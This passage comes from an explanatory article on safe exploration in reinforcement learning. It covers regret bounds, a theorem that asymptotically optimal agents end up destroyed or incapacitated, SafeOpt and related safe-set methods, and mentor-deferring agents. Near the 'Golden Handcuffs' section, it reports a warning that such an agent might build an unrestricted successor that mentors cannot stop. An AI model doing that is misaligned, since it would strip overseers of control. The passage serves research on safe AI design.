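The technician wants to commit only in the good world, but abstaining reveals nothing, so the two worlds look the same until the first commit. If a fair coin chose the world, a technician who commits at any point would have an expected regret of at least 49.5, and one who never commits would have 50. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 49.5 in at least one of the worlds. Over 1,000 days this lower bound is 499.5, which is still about half a unit per day, so regret is not sublinear.

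In the proof, the conditions move further away as the task gets longer, which is rather artificial. If the distance stayed at 100 while the task lasted a million days, the technician could commit a few times, lose a few hundred units in the bad world and know what to do from then on. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed $T$, and suggest using inescapable states to model errors that are catastrophic for a task of any length.

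### How the cautious algorithm works

When each day's conditions come independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm with sublinear expected regret. It works like this:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, and abstain on every day that falls outside it.
2. Divide the region into cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and keep an average of the rewards from each cube.
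3. Commit whenever the conditions fall in a cube that may still be good. Once the data show that committing there is harmful even on the most favorable reading, abstain in that cube for good.

The algorithm's only precaution is to stay within the radius, where it explores as freely as an ordinary optimistic learner. For a million days, $\ln T$ is about 13.8, so with $L = 1$ no commit loses more than about 14. The radius grows with $T$ because a longer task can absorb larger mistakes.

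The bound that Liaw and Plaut prove on the expected regret has two parts. The first comes from learning inside the trusted region and is of order

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\; T^{\,1 - 1/(n+2)}$$

multiplied by $L$ plus the variance of the noise. The second is $T$ times the chance that a day falls outside the region. The first part becomes much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because the algorithm learns about each cube separately and every new dimension multiplies the number of cubes. Leaving out constants and logarithms from the last column gives these rough figures.

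| Dimensions $n$ | Power of $T$ | Cubes, for a million days | Days until average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 600,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 1.8 billion | 1 million |
| 10 | 11/12 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion |

The logarithms make this worse. Even in one dimension, the task must last about 24 million days before the first part of the bound falls below the regret of never acting. The true regret may be much smaller than the bound. Liaw and Plaut note that their algorithm wastes information, since a commit in one cube also reveals something about its neighbors. But they don't expect to remove the dependence on dimension entirely.

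The second part of the bound is what the technician gives up by abstaining on unfamiliar days. Suppose the chance of a distance beyond $r$ is $1/r$. The technician then gives up as much as $1/\ln T$ per day on average, which is about 0.07 for a million days and half that for a trillion. This decline is slow, but a technician who commits on the first day instead of abstaining can face an infinite expected loss, because the average distance is infinite.

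The algorithm needs to know $L$, and the safety of the trusted region depends entirely on it. If the designer believes $L$ is 1 when it is 1,000, a single commit inside the region can cause a loss of nearly 14,000 instead of 14. The model also leaves out traps in the stricter sense. Tomorrow's conditions don't depend on what the technician does today, so no commit can make later days worse.

### An agent that has to try everything

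Theorists who study agents in completely general environments can't leave traps out. In Heaven and Hell, it seemed unfair to count the whole of $T$ against a learner for a single decision it had to make without information. Hutter therefore proposed a different standard, which compares each choice with the best one available from the learner's actual position. By this standard, a learner in Hell has made one wrong decision, and all its later ones are as good as any available.

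This idea leads to *asymptotic optimality*. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be its expected future reward under its own policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less, and let $V^*(h_t)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy could get after the same history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the scaling keeps $V$ in that range too. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

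$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1 in every *computable* environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns agents with this guarantee. It assumes that the agent's actual environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. The agent's own destruction is one such event.

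To see why, suppose a robot that keeps passing a red button has pressed it three times, without much effect, and never presses it again. Now imagine an environment identical to the real one until the fourth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could compute this environment, and it fits everything the robot has seen, so the robot's guarantee covers it. But in that environment, a robot that never presses again falls short of the best possible value by a margin that doesn't shrink, because pressing would have a value of 1 and nothing in the real environment comes close to that. This contradicts the guarantee, so the robot must press a fourth time. The same argument then applies to the fifth press and every one after it, though the presses may become rarer.

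The argument applies to any finite series of actions that a program can specify, in any recurring situation that a program can recognize. If one of these series has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot has at least a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 attempts and at least a 99.3% chance within 500. It can survive forever only if it eventually stops getting opportunities to try the series.

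The assumption about heaven is needed because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from the imaginary environment and can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far keep trying everything even if there is a heaven. They also prove a slightly weaker theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time. Such an agent may neglect an opportunity that comes up more and more rarely, but not one that recurs on a fixed share of steps.

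One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. It seemed unlikely, but the only way to be sure was to try, and not trying might have meant missing out on something enormously valuable. An asymptotically optimal agent in the same position would have to jump to find out.

### What the theorem does and does not establish

The word "incapacitated" in the paper's title has a broader meaning than usual. An event counts as inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that for a capable agent in the real world, losing every means of self-destruction would mean a huge loss of ability, though they grant that this isn't true of a chess program. Destruction can also become inaccessible in two other ways that look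 harmless. A guard could take away every dangerous object without necessarily preventing useful work, or the agent could steadily become more durable. If its first dangerous attempt has a 0.5% chance of destroying it and each later attempt has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 1%, but the chance per attempt eventually falls below any fixed probability. If the same is true of every other way to destroy it, the agent counts as incapacitated.

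The theorem also sets no deadline. An agent whose risky attempts are rare enough might run for longer than anyone needs it.

A more basic objection is that asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard. An agent in a trap meets it, because no policy can do better from there. Plaut and colleagues criticize judging an agent only relative to its earlier errors, because a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already pointed out that an agent could meet the average version of the standard by steering into traps where the best policy is simple. They added that BayesExp, an agent designed to meet this version, has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. On this view, the theorem is a reason to drop the standard but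 doesn't show that safe learning is impossible.

Cohen and colleagues partly agree, since they conclude that researchers on safe exploration need to work out what they are trying to achieve. But they stress that asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard, under which earlier mistakes don't count. Sublinear regret is stricter. It requires an agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning, and the Heaven or Hell example shows that no agent can guarantee this in every environment. Agents can achieve asymptotic optimality, but doing so leads to their destruction or incapacity wherever the theorem applies. The theorem therefore shows that no agent can guarantee both eventual optimality in every computable environment and lasting survival in an environment that keeps offering ways to be destroyed. An agent without the first guarantee may survive and still learn a great deal.

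### How much a prior can exclude

A *Bayesian* agent lacks the first guarantee. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run exactly. Its prior includes every computable environment and gives more weight to those that short programs can describe.

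Such an agent can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to this step never coming and spreads the other 50% over all possible steps, with the most weight on early ones. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the rewards will ever start falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes the first action forever. If the rewards start at step 200, the agent never finds out and gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

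An asymptotically optimal agent would keep checking. Whether the Bayesian agent is wise to stop depends on its prior, and later evidence may never correct a bad one. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with a *dogmatic prior*. For any rule of behavior that a program could follow, they construct a prior that gives high probability to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the rule, but gives 0 reward forever once it departs from it. While the agent obeys, this environment and the normal one predict the same observations, so the agent never sees evidence against it. The prior can be strong enough that the agent always believes a departure has about a 99% chance of leading to 0 reward forever. A departure is then worth less than 0.01, and the agent sticks to the rule as long as it expects to earn more than that. It might follow a rule that predicts only a third of the bits in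 a sequence correctly, when random guesses would get half of them.

Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but they report that an attempt to define a natural one failed. They also mention an exception, which is that a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually acts optimally in an MDP where it can always get from any state to any other. A bad prior does lasting damage when the agent believes that some mistakes are permanent, because that belief stops the agent from running the test that would refute it.

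In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked Cohen why the lesson wasn't to use Bayesian agents. Cohen answered that they balance learning and safety better than asymptotically optimal agents do, but that nobody can say they strike the right balance, because almost every policy is the best one under some prior. Another reader objected that the theorem covers universes where the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow, whereas people know this won't happen and so can do well without trying everything. Cohen agreed that one can be pretty sure about physics, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

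The objection weakens the theorem considerably. The proof about the red button needs an environment in which the fourth press does something that the first three did not. If the designer can assume that the button does the same thing every time, one press is enough to learn what it does, but that press may be fatal. Heaven or Hell needs only two ordinary possibilities that the learner can't distinguish beforehand, so it applies even if the laws of physics never change. To handle this case, the designer needs knowledge about actions that the agent has not tried, such as a reliable value of $L$ in the boiler example.

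Even with an accurate prior, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose an untried action has a 90% chance of giving a reward of 1 per step forever and a 10% chance of giving 0 forever, while a safe action gives 0.5 per step. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the gamble, because 0.9 is more than 0.5, and one such agent in ten ends up in Hell. A safety constraint that allowed at most a 1% chance of catastrophe would forbid the gamble and lower the agent's expected reward by 0.4 per step for as long as it runs.

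## Expanding outward from what is known to be safe

In the Heaven or Hell problem, a learner can find out about an action only by taking it, because the result of one action gives no information about the other. In physical systems, similar actions usually have similar results. If a boiler runs well below its pressure limit with a valve at 30 degrees, it is unlikely to burst at 31. Liaw and Plaut used a bound on the rate of change to limit the loss from each trial. Such a bound can also prove that some untried actions are safe, so the learner doesn't have to take them to find out.

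Let $x$ be how far the technician turns a valve beyond its usual setting, and $f(x)$ the safety margin at that setting, which must not fall below zero. The technician can read the margin at a setting only by trying it, but knows that $f(0) = 1$ and that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of $x$. It follows that

$$f(x) \ge 1 - 2|x|$$

so every setting within 0.5 of the usual one is safe. These settings make up the *safe set*, meaning the states or actions that current knowledge shows to be safe. If the technician now tries 0.4 and reads a margin of 0.8, the margin can't reach zero for at least another 0.4, so the safe set extends to 0.8.

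Suppose that beyond 0.4 the true margin falls by 1 per unit, and so reaches zero at 1.2. If the technician tries the edge of the safe set each time from then on, the search goes like this:

| Setting tried | Margin read | Safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.15 |

Each of the last three trials covers half the remaining distance to the true limit. The technician can get as close to the limit as they like without crossing it.

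Expanding outward only works if the technician can measure a safety margin that shrinks gradually. If they can only see whether the boiler has burst, every safe trial looks the same, and the change from "holds" to "burst" is a sudden jump with no finite rate. A strain gauge on the plates might help if the strain rises noticeably before the plates fail.

### The best reachable option

Suppose that the margin is negative between settings of 1.2 and 1.8, then climbs to 3 at a setting of 3.3, and that a larger margin means better performance. Someone who knew $f$ would go straight to 3.3. The technician never gets past 1.2, because the settings just beyond it are dangerous, and settles for a margin of 1. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same problem with two separate safe regions, where a search that starts in one never finds the better option in the other.

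Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, therefore judge a safe learner against the best option it could reach. If the learner can measure $f$ only to within $\epsilon$, the rate bound is $L$ and the safety threshold is $h$, it can add a setting $x$ to the safe set when some setting $x'$ already in the set satisfies

$$f(x') - \epsilon - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

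Applying this rule until no more settings qualify gives the reachable set. With an error of 0.1 and a threshold of zero, every setting the technician adds must have a true margin of at least 0.1. A stretch where the margin dips to 0.08 is safe, but the technician can't prove it, so the reachable set can't extend past that stretch.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best reachable option from noisy measurements. It models the unknown function with a *Gaussian process*, which gives a best guess and a standard deviation for every setting, and is more certain near settings that the learner has tried. In each round the algorithm does the following:

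1. It computes a lower and an upper bound on $f$ at every setting, by going some number of standard deviations $\beta$ to either side of the best guess.
2. It adds to the safe set every setting that the rate bound proves safe, starting from the lower bounds.
3. It finds the safe settings that might be the best, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound.
4. It finds the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set, which are those where a reading as high as the upper bound would prove some new setting safe.
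5. Among the settings from steps 3 and 4, it tries the one whose bounds are furthest apart.

For example, suppose the bounds for three valve settings are as follows, with $L = 2$ and a threshold of zero.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Might be best | Might enlarge the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No | Yes |

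The safe set reaches 0.75. SafeOpt tries 0.7, where the bounds are furthest apart, even though 0.7 can't be the best setting. If this raises the lower bound there to 0.45, the safe set extends to 0.925. A learner that always picked the safe setting with the highest upper bound would try 0 instead and learn nothing about the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues tested such a learner on simulated functions and found that it sometimes got stuck for this reason.

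SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every setting it tries is safe and, after a finite number of rounds, it identifies a setting whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best reachable one. This probability covers the whole run, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with more steps. The number of rounds needed grows with the size of the reachable set.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from spinal cord stimulation in injured rats, where bad electrode settings are often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and only very rarely chose an unsafe setting, while an algorithm without the safety rule soon chose one. In a test on film ratings, both algorithms started from a film the viewer had rated 5. SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, but the unrestricted algorithm's fourth did not. Researchers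 have since used the approach on real systems. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) starts from one safe drone controller and tunes it, and *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* applies a successor of SafeOpt to spinal cord stimulation in patients.

### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt assumes that trying one setting doesn't affect what the learner can do next. That is false for a moving vehicle, which can be inside its limits but moving too fast to stay there. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use a simple system whose position must stay between −20 and 20 and whose speed can change by at most 2 per step. From position 11 at speed 5, hard braking takes it to 16, 19 and 20, where it turns back. From position 12 at the same speed, the same braking takes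 it to 17, 20 and then 21, so no action can prevent the violation.

A safe set for such a system must contain state-action pairs from which some policy can respect the limits forever. Yang and colleagues call this a *feasible zone*. Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that the robot be able to return home with probability at least $\delta$. In their example with two possible routes home, suppose each is equally likely to be the real one and a wrong choice cannot be undone. Any plan for the return then succeeds half the time. The robot may therefore make the trip if $\delta = 0.5$, but if $\delta = 0.9$ it must first learn more, perhaps by viewing the routes from a place it knows how to leave.

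According to Sui and colleagues, a safe policy may not exist in this more general problem, the algorithms are much more complex, and Moldovan and Abbeel's method is not guaranteed to converge to a good policy.

But a learner that can return to safety during a trial can also get past a band of unsafe settings. *GoSafe* (2021) monitors a robot's state during each trial and switches to a safe backup policy if danger is close. The robot can then try control settings that nobody has proved safe, including ones in a separate safe region that SafeOpt would never reach. The backup works only if the robot's state reveals danger early enough, which would be true of a robot arm drifting toward a wall but not of a weld that fails without warning.

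### Choosing safe starting points

Ahmadi and colleagues' learner also expands a safe set, though it chooses only where to start the system. Suppose the system follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t$, the state must stay between −1 and 1 for one step, and the learner knows only that $a$ lies between −4 and 4. Any start within 0.25 of zero is then known to be safe. If the learner starts at 0.25 and the next state is 0.5, then $a = 2$, and the safe set grows to all starts within 0.5 of zero.

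The learner found the whole law from one measurement because it knew that the law was linear and the measurement had no noise. If it had known only a bound on the rate of change, it could have learned only about nearby states. Stronger assumptions therefore allow faster expansion, but the safety proof fails if they are wrong.

Requiring safety for longer leaves fewer starting points. If the state must stay safe for three steps, the first starting point must be within 1/64 of zero. If it must stay safe forever, the only allowed starting point is zero, which reveals nothing about $a$. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore assume, when safety must hold for an unlimited time, that every candidate system is stable. Under further mild conditions, a single run is then generally enough to identify the system.

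Safe learning can be impossible even when safety is required for only one step. Suppose the state has two components and the learner has no bound on the second one's effect. Then the only safe starting states are those where the second component is zero, and the learner can't find out from them what that component does.

### Expanding the zone and the model together

Ahmadi and colleagues' safe set grows as the data rule out candidate laws. Yang and colleagues treat this growth as a loop, in which a larger feasible zone provides more data and a better model makes it possible to prove that a larger zone is feasible. For every state and action, their algorithm keeps a list of next states that are still possible. It finds the largest zone that is feasible under all of them and collects data throughout it. It then uses a bound on the rate of change to rule out next states for actions outside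 the zone, and repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model improves.

The safe zone provably can't grow unless the learner can rule out some possible result of an action outside it. All the data come from inside the zone, so the learner needs an assumption, such as a rate bound, that connects those data to actions outside it. The final zone may still be smaller than the one someone who knew the system would find.

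The algorithm never violated a constraint in the simulations, but the assumed rate bound greatly affected the results. For the system with a position and a speed, the true rate is 1.73.

| Assumed rate bound | Rounds until no further change | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% did no harm, but one of 16% left the learner almost where it had started. The learner's starting knowledge mattered as much. In these runs, it knew exactly how the system behaved near rest. When it instead knew this only at the resting point, it found 0.04% of the zone.

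The algorithm found about 52% of the zone for a pendulum and 95.78% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. Because the algorithm approximates a step that is NP-hard to solve exactly, Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the rest of the pendulum's zone was out of reach and how much the algorithm missed. They assume the system has no randomness, and the practical algorithm works only on a grid of states and actions. Doubling the number of grid points can multiply its running time by eight.

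### Starting from a cautious policy

Larger systems need a different approach, since no computer can list every state of a fast car. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is safe under every model the learner considers plausible. This policy might come from a simulator or old data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, has a limit on the total cost of unsafe events in each episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy.

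Suppose the learner has used 4 of its budget of 10 and the estimate is 5. The total of 9 is within the budget, so the learner goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The earlier checks have kept enough of the budget free for that policy.

The learner also practices in its own model of the environment. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the learner is credited with the reward that policy could be relied on to earn from that point. The learner therefore looks for ways to earn more without triggering the takeover.

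Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They assume Gaussian noise, known bounds on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs change, and a *calibrated* model, whose stated range of uncertainty contains the truth. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks where the cautious policy came from a version of the system with different dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires, it met the constraint throughout all five repetitions and earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. But these experiments estimated uncertainty with sets of neural networks, and the proof applies only if those estimates are calibrated.

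*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the pessimistic estimate with a set of randomly drawn models. A policy must stay below the cost limit by some margin in every model. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the margin covers the difference, so the policy is safe on the real system too.

The proof can require very many models. Suppose a random model has a 1% chance of being close enough for one component of the state. Drawing 459 models then gives 99% confidence that at least one is close. If the state has four components, a model must be close for all four at once. The chance of that is one in 100 million, so the same confidence takes about 460 million models. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice, but the safety guarantee then no longer holds.

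With enough models, every policy the learner runs meets the limit on expected cost with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The learner must start with at least one policy that meets the limit by a known margin under every initially plausible model. After a finite number of episodes, it finds a policy nearly as good as any it could reach by a continuous series of safe changes. It again cannot reach a better policy if unsafe policies separate it from the starting one. On two simulated swing-up tasks, the method stayed safe in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. In three repetitions on a real race car, the method also improved on its starting policy without breaking the limit.

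Both of these methods limit an expected cost, so they can allow a rare disaster, and both restart the system after each episode. Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers every step and doesn't rely on restarts, but their algorithm handles only small systems. So none of the three strictly protects a large system from irreversible errors.

### Where the safety comes from

The valve example becomes dangerous if the margin can change by 4 per unit while the technician still believes the bound is 2. The reading at zero then proves settings safe only up to 0.25, but the technician trusts everything up to 0.5, where the margin could be −1. Even if the trial at 0.4 goes well and gives a margin of 0.8, only settings up to 0.6 are proven safe. The technician goes on to 0.8, where the margin could be −0.8. Between 0 and 0.4 the margin changed by only 0.5 per unit on average, so the technician has no reason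 to doubt the bound and may not discover the mistake until there is an accident.

Assuming too high a rate is safer but can stop the search. Suppose the valve moves in steps of 0.1 and the margin falls as in the first table. With a bound of 2, the technician reaches 1.1, and with a bound of 4, 0.9. With a bound of 12, the reading at zero is enough to show only that settings up to 0.083 are safe, so the technician can't try even the first step, 0.1.

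In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function to measure what happens when the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. SafeOpt's proof requires a rate bound and a bound on the function's *norm*, a number that summarizes how irregular the function is as a whole. The norm determines how many standard deviations wide the confidence bounds must be. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations, instead of calculating this width.

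| How SafeOpt set its bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Always two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, but too small a norm | 1,338 |
| Valid formula and the true norm | 0 |

The formula was set to allow failures in 1% of runs, or about 100. Other functions would give different counts, but these show that the algorithm's steps don't protect anyone if its inputs are wrong.

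*PACSBO* (2024) describes the same dilemma, in which too low a norm can lead to unsafe trials and too high a norm to excessive caution. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive the norm from what they usually know about a system. To keep trials safe, their alternative uses only the rate bound and a limit on measurement error. If the technician reads 0.8 at 0.4 and the error is at most 0.1, the margin there is at least 0.7, so the safe set extends to 0.75 whatever the Gaussian process predicts. If both limits are right, no trial is ever unsafe. The Gaussian process only guides the search, so the most a bad one can do is waste trials.

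Researchers disagree about whether a rate bound is easier to find. Fiedler and colleagues say that one can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers a rate bound about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead proposes overestimating the norm from data, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

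Yang and colleagues point out that a learner with an inaccurate model stays safe if the model still overestimates the danger. A cautious starting policy can likewise be slow or wasteful as long as it is safe on the real system. If the policy came from a simulator, someone must know how large the simulator's errors can be. Schiffer and Janson's learner also needed a safe controller with a margin before it could begin.

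Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the rate bound from existing data, or starting with a high value and lowering it until the search makes progress, though never below the true rate. But a learner that doesn't know the true rate can't tell when it has gone too low. Collecting new data doesn't solve the problem because, as Fiedler and colleagues note, the trials needed to collect it would already have to be safe.

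## Asking someone who already knows

A learner that can't safely collect the data it needs may be able to get it from someone else. Suppose a boiler has two unlabeled valves, one that relieves the pressure and one that bursts the boiler if opened. A new technician working alone faces a Heaven or Hell problem. If an experienced engineer is standing by, the technician can hand over the controls for one step and watch which valve the engineer opens. The technician then knows which valve is safe without anyone having opened the other.

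A *mentor* is someone the learner can ask what to do instead of trying an action itself. The mentor only has to know one safe action in each situation, which is easier than recognizing every dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues think a supervisor who watches the learner and blocks risky actions is better if the supervisor can recognize the risks, because blocking interferes less. But a supervisor may not see the danger in a complicated series of actions that they would never have carried out themselves.

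### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, then designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee starts with a prior over computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor act.

The chance that it lets the mentor act depends on how much it expects to learn. Let $w$ be Mentee's current beliefs about the environment $\nu$ and the mentor's policy $\pi$, and $w'$ its beliefs after watching the mentor for $m$ steps. The information gain is

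$$\sum_{\nu,\pi} w'(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w'(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu,\pi)}$$

The expected gain is one bit if two environments are equally likely and watching would settle which is real, but about 0.08 bits if Mentee is already 99% sure. Let $V_m$ be the expected gain from $m$ steps of watching. Mentee's probability of deferring is the average of $\min(1, \eta V_m/m)$ over all lengths $m$, with more weight on short ones. The average also includes watching periods that would have begun a few steps earlier. The designer chooses the constant $\eta$.

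Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero in the long run. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so if it kept deferring at least 1% of the time, it would eventually learn more than there was to learn. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Once Mentee has little left to learn from watching the mentor, it can accurately predict the reward from the mentor's policy, and it would switch to that policy if its own earned less. Both proofs assume that the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

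Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of having a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The test favored Mentee in one respect, since the agent's prior covered only mentors that choose at random from some set of directions in each cell, as this mentor did.

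Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts on its own, it may generalize badly from what it has seen and destroy itself.

### Pessimism about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to prevent such errors by making the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar situations. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward, on a per-step scale, falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, this expected reward is at most

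$$(1-p) - Lp = 1 - (L+1)p$$

With $L = 999$, the mentor therefore takes over as soon as $p$ reaches 0.2%.

The prior includes every computable environment, including one that looks exactly like the real one until someone presses a red button, and then gives $-L$ forever. Nothing the agent sees before the first press counts against this possibility. The imaginary penalty stops the agent from being the first to press, whereas in the destruction theorem an imaginary reward behind the button forced the agent to keep pressing it.

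Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize an event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ for a constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ on its own before a mentor has caused it. If the shortest program for an event is 20 bits longer, $L$ must be about a million times as large for the same guarantee.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with a probability of $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 1% at step one million. This lets it learn to do about as well as its best mentor would from whatever position the agent has reached. But no computer could run the agent exactly, and it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. It may also never reach a result that takes more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable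 to stop.

### Risks that multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* examines how often a learner has to ask, without assuming a Bayesian agent. In each round $t$ the learner sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole task is the product of the payoffs:

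$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The paper defines regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the task minus the learner's. Small risks add up over a long task, so the paper requires total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as tasks get longer. The learner never sees the payoffs, because surviving a round doesn't reveal how likely disaster was. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

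To ask less than every time, the learner has to reuse old answers. The paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that an answer the mentor gave in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Plaut and colleagues use X-rays as an example. If a doctor has judged a 3 mm spot, the same judgment should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot of similar density and location. This assumption could fail if the risk jumped at 3 mm and the description measured only size. They reply that a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

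Even with local generalization, a learner that asks on a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another.

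Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, $L = 1$, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the task is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

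The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the engineer may open the relief valve whenever the pressure exceeds some threshold that the technician doesn't know. Each answer then rules out a range of thresholds, which helps the technician decide what to do at other pressures. In the impossibility proof, the mentor's choices have no such pattern.

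The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the policy proposes. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk from each. As the task gets longer, both the regret and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero, at least if the situations are random and not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the class of policies must satisfy a stricter condition for this to hold.

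### Environments that change for good

In that model the learner's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to a learner that also has to earn reward in an environment where its actions can permanently change what happens next. They start the learner and the mentor separately from the same state and compare their total rewards, so a learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven pays for it at every later step. The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

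1. Take an algorithm that learns the mentor's action after every step, and make it ask at random on only $k$ of the $T$ steps on average. It then makes about $T/k$ times as many mistakes.
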